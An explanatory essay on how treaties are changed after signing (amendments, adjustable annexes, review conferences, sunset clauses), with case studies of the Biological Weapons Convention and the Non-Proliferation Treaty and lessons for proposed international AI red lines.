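# Review conferences, adjustment procedures and sunset clauses: how treaties are kept current, and what this means for AI red lines

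## How treaties change after they are signed

Many treaties regulate a technology or its products, such as nuclear weapons, disease agents, pesticides and the gases that thin the ozone layer. Negotiators write these treaties based on what they know at the time, but the technology keeps changing afterwards. States have therefore included ways to change the rules later, such as regular conferences of the members, lists that members can change by vote, panels of scientists, and rules that lapse on a set date. The design of these procedures now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because campaigners want states to agree on AI red lines, which are agreed prohibitions on AI behaviours, capabilities or uses considered unacceptable in any circumstances. Some of the proposed red lines concern systems that nobody has built yet.

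A ban written early may prohibit the wrong thing. David Collingridge described the dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). By the time the need is clear, the technology has become part of the economy and change is expensive. One response, which *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes in general terms, is to keep regulation flexible enough to change as people learn more. Between states, however, a ban that is easy to change may be bargained away by governments that want the forbidden technology for themselves or are under pressure from companies that would profit from it.

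A treaty rule may need correcting because it is too loose for what the technology has become, too strict for what the danger proved to be, or both. For example, a treaty might cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model, a kind of limit that *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines. AI would keep improving under the cap because training data and algorithms would improve. After some years, a model within the limit might do what the negotiators had feared from a model beyond it, and the cap would be too loose. If researchers had meanwhile found dependable ways to make large models safe, the cap would also be too strict, because it would still block useful systems that no longer posed the risk.

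A procedure that makes it easy to tighten a rule that is too weak will often also make it easy to relax one that is too strict. Finke expects firms with money in advanced AI to try to meet the formal condition for relaxing a limit whether or not the danger has passed, and thinks other actors might spend resources on keeping a limit after the reason for it is gone.

### Consent and the ordinary rules

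No world legislature can change a treaty without its members' consent. A state takes on treaty obligations by consenting to them, and the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, sets the default rules for how it does so. For most major treaties, a state first signs and later ratifies, which means it formally consents to be bound, usually after approval at home, often by parliament. A state that has consented, and for which the treaty is in force, is called a state party. Ratification is slow and sometimes never happens. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and thirty years later some of them still have not.

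An amendment, meaning a change to the treaty's text, goes through the same process. Where a treaty has no amendment rules of its own, Articles 39 to 41 of the Vienna Convention apply, and the parties amend it by agreement. Whoever proposes a change for all parties must notify every contracting state, and each may take part in the decision and the negotiation. The amendment binds only the states that join it. The old text still governs a non-joining party's relations with all other parties, including those that accepted the amendment. A state that joins the treaty later is bound by the amended version by default, but by the old version in its relations with parties that did not accept the amendment.

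When only some parties accept an amendment, the result is what the United Nations, in a handbook on the final clauses of treaties, calls "different regimes under the same treaty". It gives the example of the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the parties amended in 1995 to enlarge its supervising committee from ten experts to eighteen. When the amendment took effect in 2002, the committee should, on a strict reading, have had eighteen members for the states that had accepted it and ten for the rest. The parties avoided this by treating the amendment as binding on all of them.

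States are less willing to accept changes that would burden them. *Treaty Amendment Procedures*, a survey of environmental agreements, cites the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants, whose parties had added 20 substances to the original 12. Australia had accepted none of the 20, India eight and China 11. When a party refuses an amendment, the old text still governs its relations with every other party, so a few refusals can fragment a treaty quickly. Among six parties there are 15 pairs of states, and the old text governs five of them if one party refuses and nine if two do. ICCAT, the commission that manages Atlantic tuna, tells its members to expect different provisions for different parties "for a time", though nothing in the ordinary rules ensures that this period will be short.

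When most parties tighten a ban that was too loose, a state that does not accept the change remains bound only by the original text. Parties that relax a ban that was too strict still owe the original prohibition to every party that refused the change. A country can hardly build a forbidden weapon while keeping its promise to one party not to build it, so a single party's refusal could, in law at least, keep the whole prohibition in force. Unless the treaty itself allows such side agreements, article 41 also bars a few parties from relaxing the ban among themselves if this would affect the other parties' rights or defeat the treaty's purpose.

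Under article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty can end, or a party can withdraw from it, as the treaty provides or at any time if all the parties consent. If a treaty has no exit clause, the parties are presumed under article 56 to have no right to leave, unless they intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. In August 1997, North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. According to the United Nations handbook, the Secretary-General concluded that the negotiators seemed to have left one out deliberately, and that North Korea could not withdraw unless every other party agreed.

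A state may also plead a fundamental change of circumstances under article 62. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. Ordinary technical progress seems unlikely to qualify, since the negotiators of a technology treaty generally know that the technology will advance.

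Treaties offer little guidance on ending a rule once it has achieved its purpose. Finke compared eight treaties and treaty regimes, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Their clauses mostly deal with a state that wants to leave while the problem still exists.

### Ways round the ordinary rules

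Many treaties put the details in an annex or schedule, a list or table attached to the main text, which the parties can change by vote. They usually vote at a conference of the parties, where every member has a seat. According to the Institut de Droit International (2023), a learned society of international lawyers, such conferences spread with the environmental agreements that followed the Stockholm conference of 1972, and most meet every year or every second year. Under the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, the parties must first try for consensus, which means adoption without a vote or any party's formal objection. If that fails, three quarters of those present and voting can change most annexes, but changing a country's entry in the annex of emission targets requires that country's written consent. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer goes further, since an adjustment, a change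 to its existing controls, binds every party without ratification. When a treaty has different procedures for different kinds of change, it matters who decides which procedure applies to a proposal. At ICCAT, the Atlantic tuna commission, an amendment counts as creating new obligations as soon as one party considers that it does.

Under a non-objection procedure, a proposed change takes effect unless enough parties object within a set time. Under a 1958 agreement on motor vehicle equipment, states have three months to object to a change in a technical regulation. One objection from a country applying that regulation blocks the change; otherwise it takes effect two months later. The 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances allows eighteen months for objections. Under the 1999 convention against the financing of terrorism, a proposal to extend the annex counts as adopted unless a third of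 the parties object within 180 days, although states must still ratify it. Non-objection procedures prevent busy governments from holding up a change by doing nothing. They don't help when a government really opposes the change and one objection is enough to block it.

An opt-out lets a state reject a particular change, by lodging an objection or reservation, while staying in the treaty. The Rotterdam Convention, which governs trade in hazardous chemicals, allows opt-outs for some changes but not others. A party that cannot accept a new annex has one year to give notice, after which the annex takes effect for everyone else. Parties cannot opt out of changes to the list of controlled chemicals, but they can add an entry only by consensus. States seem willing to be outvoted if they can opt out, or to be bound without ratifying if they could have blocked the decision, but much less willing to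 give up both protections. The weakness of the opt-out is that the states most attached to a dangerous practice have the most reason to use it.

Parties can also agree on what the text means without changing it. They usually do this at a review conference, a periodic meeting to examine how the treaty is working. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take account of later agreements between the parties about its meaning, and of later practice that shows such agreement. Neither needs ratification, but both need a common understanding. The International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, holds that the parties must know of the interpretation and accept it, though a party's silence can count as acceptance when the circumstances call for a reaction. In 2014 the Commission's rapporteur, Georg Nolte, examined the decisions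 of conferences of parties as one source of such agreements. Reinterpretation works best on broad wording, especially a general-purpose criterion, which defines a ban by the purpose of an activity and so covers technologies not yet invented. It is much better suited to extending a prohibition to a new technique than to removing one that the text plainly contains.

A scientific advisory panel is a standing body of experts that reports to the parties on technical change. The Kyoto Protocol, for instance, has a Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice. Some treaties also have written criteria that a substance or species must meet before the parties put it on a list, so that the experts have a defined question to answer. Letting experts make the decision is harder. Finke considers requiring states to get approval from a council of AI safety specialists before relaxing a limit,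 and sees why governments might object. The council could be more or less cautious than they are, and could weigh mass unemployment against the danger of uncontrolled AI quite differently.

A sunset clause ends a rule or an agreement on a set date unless the parties renew it. In most treaties a restriction survives a deadlock, but under a sunset clause it lapses unless its supporters can find the votes to renew it. Finke counts as the main attraction that everyone can tell when the date has come. However, companies that expect the limit to lapse can spend the last years preparing for it, and lobbyists know when to press their case. The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the tonnage and guns of warships, had a looser form of sunset clause. After a minimum term of about 14 years, any one party could end the treaty with two years' notice, and Japan did. A snapback has the opposite effect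 to a sunset clause, because it restores suspended restrictions unless there is a decision to keep them suspended, so deadlock favours the restriction.

### Why this matters for AI red lines

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes the international debate on red lines as largely about capabilities, and critics call bans on capabilities that do not yet exist premature. "You can't ban something that doesn't exist" is the subtitle of Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, and ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) recommends incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems instead. A common reply is that such bans can be revised. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, as reproduced in Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action on the Regulation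 and Prohibition*, calls for a prohibition that states should not lift before there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable. The Global Call for AI Red Lines leaves the exact lines to later talks between scientists and diplomats. Supporters of early action can add that waiting is also risky, since governments may lose the ability to restrain AI at all as chips spread and training methods become easier to distribute, as *The Closing Window* (2026) argues. But revising a ban requires a procedure, and Finke notes that the mechanism for weakening or ending an AI agreement has received little attention.

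States have tried most of the available procedures for changing a treaty. Five questions help compare these procedures, and the answers may depend on whether the parties want to tighten or relax a rule.

1. What is fixed, and what can change? A treaty may fix its purpose and leave a list open, or fix the list and leave the meaning of its terms to later conferences.
2. Who can start a change? It may be any party, a minimum number of parties, an expert body, or simply the arrival of a date.
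3. What vote does the change need? Consensus gives every party a veto, and a majority vote may still have ratification to come.
4. What applies if the parties agree on nothing? The old rule may stand, lapse or come back into force.
5. Who can escape? A state may be able to opt out of one change, remain under the old text, or leave the treaty altogether.

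## The Biological Weapons Convention: a broad ban reviewed every five years

The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapon and has 189 parties. Its negotiators finished the text in 1971, shortly before scientists first spliced together genes from different organisms. Since the treaty came into force in 1975, biologists have learned to read whole genomes, edit them and build viruses from mail-order DNA. The parties have never amended the ban, and have spent much of that time trying, mostly without success, to agree on how to verify compliance.

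### A ban defined by purpose

Under Article I, each party promises never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic [disease-preventing], protective or other peaceful purposes". The promise also covers weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. The treaty bans any biological agent or toxin unless there is a peaceful reason for having it in that amount, rather than listing forbidden germs or techniques. This rule is the best-known general-purpose criterion in arms control. A laboratory can keep a small stock of anthrax bacteria to test vaccines, but it could hardly find a peaceful reason for keeping tonnes of them.

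Article I's purpose test bans the use of new techniques to make weapons and allows new medical uses, without the parties having to vote on either. The United States once developed botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now inject it to treat muscle spasms. The parties did not have to take the toxin off a list or agree an exemption to allow this. Unlike Article I, the cap on computing power in the previous section fixes a number, so it would go out of date, becoming too loose in some cases and too strict in others.

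Many analysts say the ban's breadth is the reason the treaty has covered the life sciences for five decades, according to *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2025), one of the observer Richard Guthrie's reports from the treaty's meetings. Delegates drafting new measures in August 2025 drew the same lesson, and several wanted the text to be "technology-agnostic" so that it would still make sense when today's worries had passed.

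Amendments would have been a poor way to keep the convention current with advances in biology. Under Article XI, an amendment takes effect only once a majority of the parties have accepted it, and even then it binds only those that have accepted it. Each update could therefore have left the parties with different obligations.

### What a review conference can decide

Article XII required only one review conference, five years after the treaty came into force. The parties held it in 1980 and have arranged more since. The ninth met in 2022 and the tenth is due in 2027. CBW Events reported that in December 2025 the parties were still discussing whether to make the five-year interval a formal rule.

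The article's only instruction about technology is that the review must take into account "any new scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention". It doesn't specify who should gather the evidence, how the parties should assess it or what they should do if it worries them. At the conferences, the parties have looked at the science briefly, alongside everything else on the agenda, and many governments now accept that this is not enough. Spotting a development is easier than working out what it means for preventing hostile use. Everyone noticed the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but understanding its implications took longer, and opinions changed as scientists gained experience with it.

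The conferences have been most useful in getting the parties to agree on what the text means. Article I does not mention using biological weapons. The 1925 Geneva Protocol already banned their use in war, but many states had joined it on condition that they could retaliate in kind. In 1996 Iran proposed amending the Convention to ban use explicitly. The Fourth Review Conference instead declared that any use of biological agents or toxins for other than peaceful purposes is effectively a violation of Article I, since a state must have a weapon to use it and Article I bans having one. The declaration gave all the parties the same reading immediately, without requiring ratification.

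The same conference confirmed that Article I applies to genetic engineering, molecular biology and the results of genome studies, expanding a shorter list from 1986. In 2006 the Sixth Review Conference confirmed that the ban covers both natural and artificially created agents, and their components.

Such declarations are fairly easy to agree on when they only confirm what a purpose test already implies, but harder when they would settle a disputed boundary. In December 2025 Iran argued that new biological developments with a significant chemical aspect belonged under the separate treaty on chemical weapons. CBW Events pointed out that if members of the chemical treaty likewise left developments with a significant biological aspect to the biological treaty, neither treaty would cover a weapon with both aspects. The parties could also narrow the ban by interpretation, although the need for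 consensus makes this difficult too.

The second review conference, in 1986, also created a reporting scheme. Under these confidence-building measures, governments send annual returns describing relevant laboratories, disease outbreaks and similar matters. The number of returns first passed one hundred in 2023, when 106 governments sent one. It rose to 113 in 2024 and had reached 117, about 62 per cent of the parties, by 9 December 2025, the sixth record year in a row. Bhutan told the August 2025 meeting that the main obstacle was a shortage of resources, not of political will, and other delegations agreed. Governments still dispute whether they are obliged to send a return. Even a full set of returns would not show who was obeying the treaty, because governments describe their own activities and nobody has the authority to check.

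A review conference cannot impose a new legal duty. It can ask a working group to negotiate one, but the result would have to be an amendment or a new agreement, and each state would then decide whether to accept it.

The ban has no end date, but most of what the review conferences set up is temporary. The 2022 conference scheduled annual meetings only from 2023 to 2026 (BWC Meeting of States Parties, *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties*, 2025), and added a fourth member to the treaty's three-person secretariat only until 2027. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a renewal. If they deadlock, the ban stays in force but the temporary arrangements lapse. In 2016 the Eighth Review Conference failed to agree on a programme of work, and the parties adopted one for 2018 to 2020 at their annual meeting in 2017.

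### The verification protocol that failed in 2001

Biological weapons are unusually hard to inspect for. Inspectors at a nuclear or chemical plant can compare the quantity of material going in with the quantity coming out. This method does not work for living organisms, because they reproduce and die. A state that has destroyed its stockpile can also regrow one from a small sample.

The parties nevertheless asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether verification was technically possible. In September 1993 the group listed 21 possible measures, both on-site and remote, and concluded that some would strengthen the Convention. A special conference in 1994 created an Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol.

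By 2001 the group's chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had proposed a complete text that would have required states to declare their most relevant facilities and accept visits and investigations. In July the United States rejected both the text and the approach behind it. American officials argued that the inspections would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and company secrets at risk. Because the group worked by consensus, this ended the negotiation, although some delegates wanted to continue. At the Fifth Review Conference later that year, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate. The parties suspended the conference for a year, and it never produced a declaration on what the treaty meant.

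The consensus rule was only one obstacle to the protocol. Frederico Meyer, a Brazilian diplomat who was in Geneva for the last stages of the talks, recalled that the states were still far apart on many fundamental issues. Even if a majority had adopted the protocol by vote, it would have bound only the states that ratified it. The United States, with one of the world's largest biotechnology industries, would presumably not have joined.

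The failure had lasting effects. According to CBW Events, nobody has thoroughly examined the technical side of verifying the Convention since 1993. The Ad Hoc Group's mandate still formally exists. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) records that when the parties created a new working group in 2022, they specified that it did not replace the Ad Hoc Group.

### Sixty days to design a science body

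The Ninth Review Conference, in 2022, ended what its president, Leonardo Bencini of Italy, called a 21-year deadlock. It created a Working Group on strengthening the Convention, with seven topics that included verification, science and finance. The group was given 15 working days a year from 2023 to 2026 and had to decide by consensus. The conference also decided "to develop with a view to establishing" a mechanism to review scientific developments and advise the parties. The phrase is vague because the drafters kept removing detail in the last week so that everyone would agree. The Working Group then had to design the mechanism.

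Governments began with two designs, a panel or board with limited membership and a body open to experts from every state that wished to take part. A small body can get through technical evidence more easily, while an open one lets every government influence what the advice covers. Most governments came to accept a mixture, in which a Review Group would include all the parties and a smaller Reporting Committee of independent experts would do more of the technical work. In February 2026 they settled on a committee of up to 25 members, according to CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026). The chemical weapons treaty's advisory board, which served as a model, also has 25 members.

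Choosing the experts proved difficult, partly because the Convention has only three regional groups, left over from the Cold War, and Russia has declared itself a group of one. In February 2026 support grew for a plan in which the chair of the mechanism would draw up a list from governments' nominations, and the review conference would approve the whole list at once. But the chair would have to draw up the first list before the mechanism existed, because the conference that was supposed to create the mechanism would not yet have met.

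Another dispute was over whether the experts' reports should need consensus. Scientists often use the word to mean broad agreement, but diplomats use it to mean that nobody objects, which would let a single expert block a finding. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that many of the governments asking for consensus said they could accept a report that set out differing views. Speakers at an August 2026 event reported by UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, thought it was often more useful to record dissent openly.

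Governments also disagreed about whether the mechanism should continue after each five-year cycle until a review conference ended it, or expire unless the conference renewed it. Because the conferences decide by consensus, a single party could end the mechanism by blocking its renewal, but not if it continued by default.

For urgent topics, the draft allowed the chair of the mechanism to propose a temporary group of experts under a non-objection procedure. States would then not have to wait up to five years for the next review conference, but a single government could still block the group.

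These differences seem too small to explain four years of talks on the science body, which has been delayed mainly because governments tied it to older disputes. Article X gives the parties a right to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Many developing countries see this as what they get in return for joining the treaty, and object when richer states refuse export licences or impose sanctions. Exporting states want to keep the right to refuse a sale that might help someone make a weapon. The 2022 conference therefore promised a second mechanism, for international cooperation, and neither mechanism is likely to pass without the other. The science body has had to wait while diplomats argued about who should pay into a cooperation fund and whether recipients should pay part of the cost of their projects. Iran has also insisted on equal treatment for every part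 of the group's mandate, including verification. Transfer controls were still deeply contested after the August 2026 session, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

The parties had a chance to adopt both mechanisms early. In December 2024 Meyer, by then the Working Group's chair, proposed a draft decision for a special conference in 2025. On the second-to-last evening of the session, Russia interpreted the group's mandate in a way that ruled this out. Thirty-nine states, including the United States, later backed a paper with the opposite interpretation. The paper did not change the outcome, because a special conference would itself have needed consensus.

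In 2025 the group moved from ideas to wording. In August it spent two weeks on a text that Meyer had compiled, and most delegations wanted the two mechanisms first. In December it spent five days on a 29-page draft and had just reached page 21 when time ran out. Russia spoke more often than any other delegation, and Guthrie, who was in the room, could not tell whether its diplomats were being thorough or stalling. Iran kept reviving proposals that no other delegation had supported. At Canada's suggestion, Meyer began to drop any amendment that only one delegation backed, telling the room that "consensus here is not a veto". This saved time on small points, but a state could still refuse the final report.

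Like Russia and Iran, the United States raised objections. In February 2026 it wanted to delete references to fair geographical and gender representation in the science mechanism. In August it opposed letting donors that are not parties to the treaty, such as the European Union, pay into the cooperation fund, and every other delegation that spoke disagreed. Money is a wider problem, because the first round of new measures would cost two to three times the treaty's present budget of only about $2 million a year.

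When the August 2026 session opened, the group had used 50 working days on substance and had ten left, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). A week earlier, ministers from Iran and Russia had agreed to cooperate more closely in international forums, and named the Convention as one of them. Delegates still made progress on the science body. They agreed that the Review Group would report to the parties every year and give each review conference a five-year compilation, and they agreed on how to replace experts who leave early. By the end, delegates had accepted 93.5 per cent of the draft, formally or informally. That figure overstates the progress, because the remainder included some of the hardest questions, such as when later bodies would need consensus. The agreement on individual passages also has no effect unless the group adopts the whole report.

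The remaining five days were for the tenth and last session, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists for 7 to 11 December 2026. The session opened on the 7th with a video message from UN Secretary-General António Guterres and had produced no result by then. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026), Guterres noted that the Convention still had no permanent body to assess science and no means of verifying compliance.

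If the group adopts its report, the Tenth Review Conference must still approve the mechanisms in 2027, and governments could reopen the text there. Meyer has suggested finding ways for that conference to put some decisions into effect immediately instead of waiting for the next one in 2032. Bencini has warned that the whole process could collapse if the group fails. Some delegates already wonder whether a different forum would work better. Guthrie considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol an obvious choice. It has no article on peaceful cooperation, so nobody could make science advice conditional on such an article.

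### Current law without a judge

One objection is that the ban has stayed current only on paper, because the parties have no agreed way to decide whether someone has broken it. Meyer opened the August 2026 session with recent reports of AI being used to design viruses that do not exist in nature, which are a useful test case. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used an AI model to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked.

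Article I covers artificial viruses as well as natural ones, as the 2006 declaration confirms. Viruses that kill bacteria have an obvious peaceful use, since they could help treat infections that resist antibiotics. But suppose a military laboratory used the same method to design a virus that infects people, and said it needed the virus to develop a vaccine. Whether this broke the treaty would depend on the laboratory's real purpose and how much virus it made, and no international body is responsible for investigating either.

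Other governments could ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. Russia tried both in 2022, accusing the United States of running military biological programmes in Ukraine. The United States and Ukraine denied this. The parties held a special meeting but reached no common conclusion, and the Security Council then voted down a Russian proposal for an investigation. If the accusation was false, the procedure gave the two countries no authoritative way to clear their names. In a future case, a guilty state may hold a veto in the Council and could use it to block an investigation.

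The proposed science body would not fill this gap. Speakers at the UNIDIR event agreed that it should be strictly advisory. It could tell governments what AI design tools make possible, and so help them know what to look for, but it could not rule on what a particular laboratory was doing. The Working Group's draft leaves compliance to another working group, which might meet for 20 days a year and would also decide by consensus.

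The Soviet Union's conduct supports the objection. It helped to negotiate the Convention, joined it and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The First Review Conference met the following year and could not establish the truth. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. The programme's scientists had worked on genetically altered germs, which Article I covered from the start, so neither better wording nor more frequent scientific reviews would have stopped them.

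Guthrie points out that biological weapons have not become widespread, though many commentators feared they would, and gives the Convention much of the credit. That may be right, but these weapons also have military drawbacks, since they act slowly and can infect the attacker's own side, so it is hard to tell how much the treaty contributed.

The broad wording has a clearer effect within countries, where courts can apply it. Article IV requires each party to enforce the ban on its own territory, and Britain's Biological Weapons Act of 1974 repeats the purpose test almost word for word. A British court can hear evidence about what a person intended to do with a virus, however they made it. Between states the wording has less effect, but a government cannot argue that the treaty is too old to cover a weapon based on a new technique. If it wants such a weapon, it has to hide the work or lie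 about its purpose.

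## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: an expiry date given up for stronger reviews

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* took effect in 1970. Unlike the biological weapons ban, which never had an end date, it required its members to decide after 25 years how much longer to keep it. In 1995 they made it permanent, and the states without nuclear weapons received promises of disarmament and stronger reviews in return. The last three review conferences, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, ended without agreement on substance.

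The treaty has 191 parties and gives them different duties. Five of them (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) count as nuclear-weapon states because they exploded a nuclear device before 1967. They promise not to help others acquire nuclear weapons and, under Article VI, to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They also have a right to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined.

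### Three clauses on change

Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the votes of a majority of all the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party that sits on the IAEA's 35-seat Board of Governors. The same states must ratify it before it takes effect. More than thirty governments can therefore each block an amendment by voting against it or by not ratifying it. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the 1995 conference, called these procedures "seemingly impossible" in *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (Dhanapala and Rydell, 2005). The parties have never amended the treaty.

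The same article required a review conference after five years and allowed a majority of the parties to call another every five years after that. The conferences check whether the treaty's purposes and provisions "are being realised".

Article X.2 called for a conference after 25 years to decide, by a majority of all the parties, whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". The nuclear-weapon states wanted a permanent treaty from the beginning. According to the Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995), Italy, Germany and Sweden were among those that hesitated. They wanted a chance to reconsider if many other countries built nuclear weapons anyway.

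This was an unusual sunset clause because the parties could choose how long to extend the treaty but could not choose to end it. The treaty also had no provision for what would happen if no option won a majority.

### The bargain of 1995

While the treaty's duration was undecided, the non-nuclear states had leverage over the nuclear-weapon states. The United States, Russia, Britain and France had made permanent extension a major aim of their foreign policy, and in the weeks before the conference they offered concessions. The United States stopped demanding a right to leave the planned nuclear test ban after ten years. On 6 April, France and Britain gave up a proposed exemption for safety tests. Five days later, all five nuclear-weapon states backed a Security Council resolution on protecting non-nuclear states from nuclear attack.

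The non-nuclear states could not press this advantage very far, because many of them feared that their own neighbours might build the bomb if the treaty weakened. Supporters of permanent extension also sent ambassadors and trade officials around the world to campaign for it, and some governments promised their votes in return for aid or trade favours. By the time the conference opened on 17 April, supporters had counted commitments from a bare majority. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries with more than a hundred members in the treaty, could not agree on an alternative.

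A narrow victory would have been legal but politically damaging, since a large minority might have felt forced into a permanent treaty. Most non-aligned countries wanted a secret ballot to protect governments from pressure, while the Western states wanted an open one. The parties never settled this dispute.

South Africa, which had dismantled its nuclear weapons and joined the treaty in 1991, proposed a compromise. It supported permanent extension but asked for stronger reviews and a declaration of principles as a "yardstick" for judging whether the parties kept their promises. Indonesia, which had led a rival proposal for renewable 25-year periods, pressed for explicit links between the documents. The Arab states, led by Egypt, withheld their support until the conference addressed Israel's nuclear weapons.

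On 11 May the parties adopted three decisions and a resolution on the Middle East without a vote. In the extension decision, reproduced in NTI's *Decisions and Resolution Adopted at the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference* (1995), they declared that the treaty would continue indefinitely "as a majority exists" for that outcome. Opponents could accept this wording without saying they agreed with the majority. The extension was legally binding, but the decisions on reviews and principles were only political commitments.

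| What the parties promised in 1995 | What followed |
|---|---|
| A review conference every five years, with preparatory meetings in each of the three years before it | The parties kept up the meetings, though they held the 2020 conference in 2022 |
| A finished test ban treaty by 1996 | Negotiators met the deadline, but the treaty is still not in force |
| Immediate talks on a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons | There is still no such treaty |
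| "Systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals | The United States and Russia made large cuts, but reductions later stalled |
| Practical steps towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | There is no such zone, and Israel remains outside the NPT |
| New nuclear supplies only for states that accept inspections of all their nuclear activities | Supplier states later made an exception for India |

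The non-nuclear states got the meetings they had asked for, but much less of the disarmament. The test ban cannot take effect until nine more states ratify it, including the United States, Russia and China, as Kimball (2026) notes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*. Since New START expired in February 2026, there have been no agreed limits on the American and Russian arsenals.

### Did permanence waste the leverage or save the treaty?

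The timing of the concessions supports the view that the non-nuclear states gave up their leverage for too little in return. The nuclear-weapon states moved quickly on the test ban while the NPT's future was undecided, but France and China tested nuclear weapons within months of the extension. According to *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020), many developing countries had feared that a permanent treaty would let the five nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons for ever without having to account for them. Renewable 25-year periods would have given these countries another chance to bargain in about 2020.

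Defenders of the extension can point to NTI's view that the treaty and the arrangements around it prevented a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states, and that governments could hardly rebuild the treaty today. If its survival had been uncertain in 2020, some governments might have started preparing to build weapons in case it failed. Making the treaty permanent removed that reason to prepare, although it is impossible to know how many governments would have acted on it.

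The recent deadlocks do not show that another extension conference would have failed. Extension needed only a majority, so Russia or Iran could not have blocked it alone. A large enough group of dissatisfied states could have, and that possibility gave the non-nuclear states their leverage.

They did keep one legal threat, which was to withdraw. Any party may leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". Dhanapala and Rydell warned that disappointed states might use this right even if they did not want nuclear weapons. But leaving makes a state look like a future nuclear power, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, in 2003.

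The bargain's main weakness was probably that it exchanged a binding, permanent concession for promises with no penalty for delay. The parties relied on the review conferences to keep pressure on the nuclear-weapon states. They could instead have made the treaty last in a way that kept some pressure on those states, for example by renewing it automatically unless a majority objected.

### More reviews, but not more agreement

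Two of the four review conferences before 1995 adopted a final declaration, in 1975 and 1985. The 1995 conference extended the treaty but failed to agree on a review of the previous five years. Since then, two of the six conferences have agreed on a substantive document. With so few conferences, this record does not prove that the new system made agreement harder, but it shows no sign that the system helped.

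In 2000 the parties agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament. The 2005 conference failed, but in 2010 the parties adopted a plan of 64 actions, 22 of them on nuclear disarmament. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, citing a monitoring report, said the plan had generally not been implemented by the 2015 conference.

The 2010 document had also called for a regional conference on the proposed Middle East zone. The conference had still not met by 2015, and Arab states wanted it to begin by March 2016. Physics Today's *Nonproliferation treaty talks end in acrimony* (2015) reports that the United States, Britain and Canada rejected this deadline, and the review ended without agreement. In 2022 Russia blocked the final document because it referred to Russia's occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

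Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, president of the 2026 conference, tried to avoid a third failure by circulating a draft early. He revised it four times. The text shrank from 13 pages to eight, according to Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

Many of the cuts made the document easier for the nuclear-weapon states to accept. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the first draft with the last. Viet had removed references to the urgency of disarmament, criticism of states expanding their arsenals, and the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. He had also removed a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control, which had appeared alongside measures on the risks of emerging technologies.

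The last revision also weakened a plan to make the five more accountable. Under earlier drafts, they would have presented national reports for discussion in every review cycle, as Elbahtimy (2026) explains in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*. The final draft asked for this only in the next cycle and in a "private plenary", which probably meant excluding campaigners and international organisations. Viet also dropped paragraphs on North Korea and on safety at Zaporizhzhia, apparently because of Russian objections. The United States tried to remove support for the test ban, but most other parties insisted on keeping it.

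One paragraph remained in brackets because the parties had not agreed on it. It expressed concern about states that broke their inspection agreements and said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and complained that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under international inspection.

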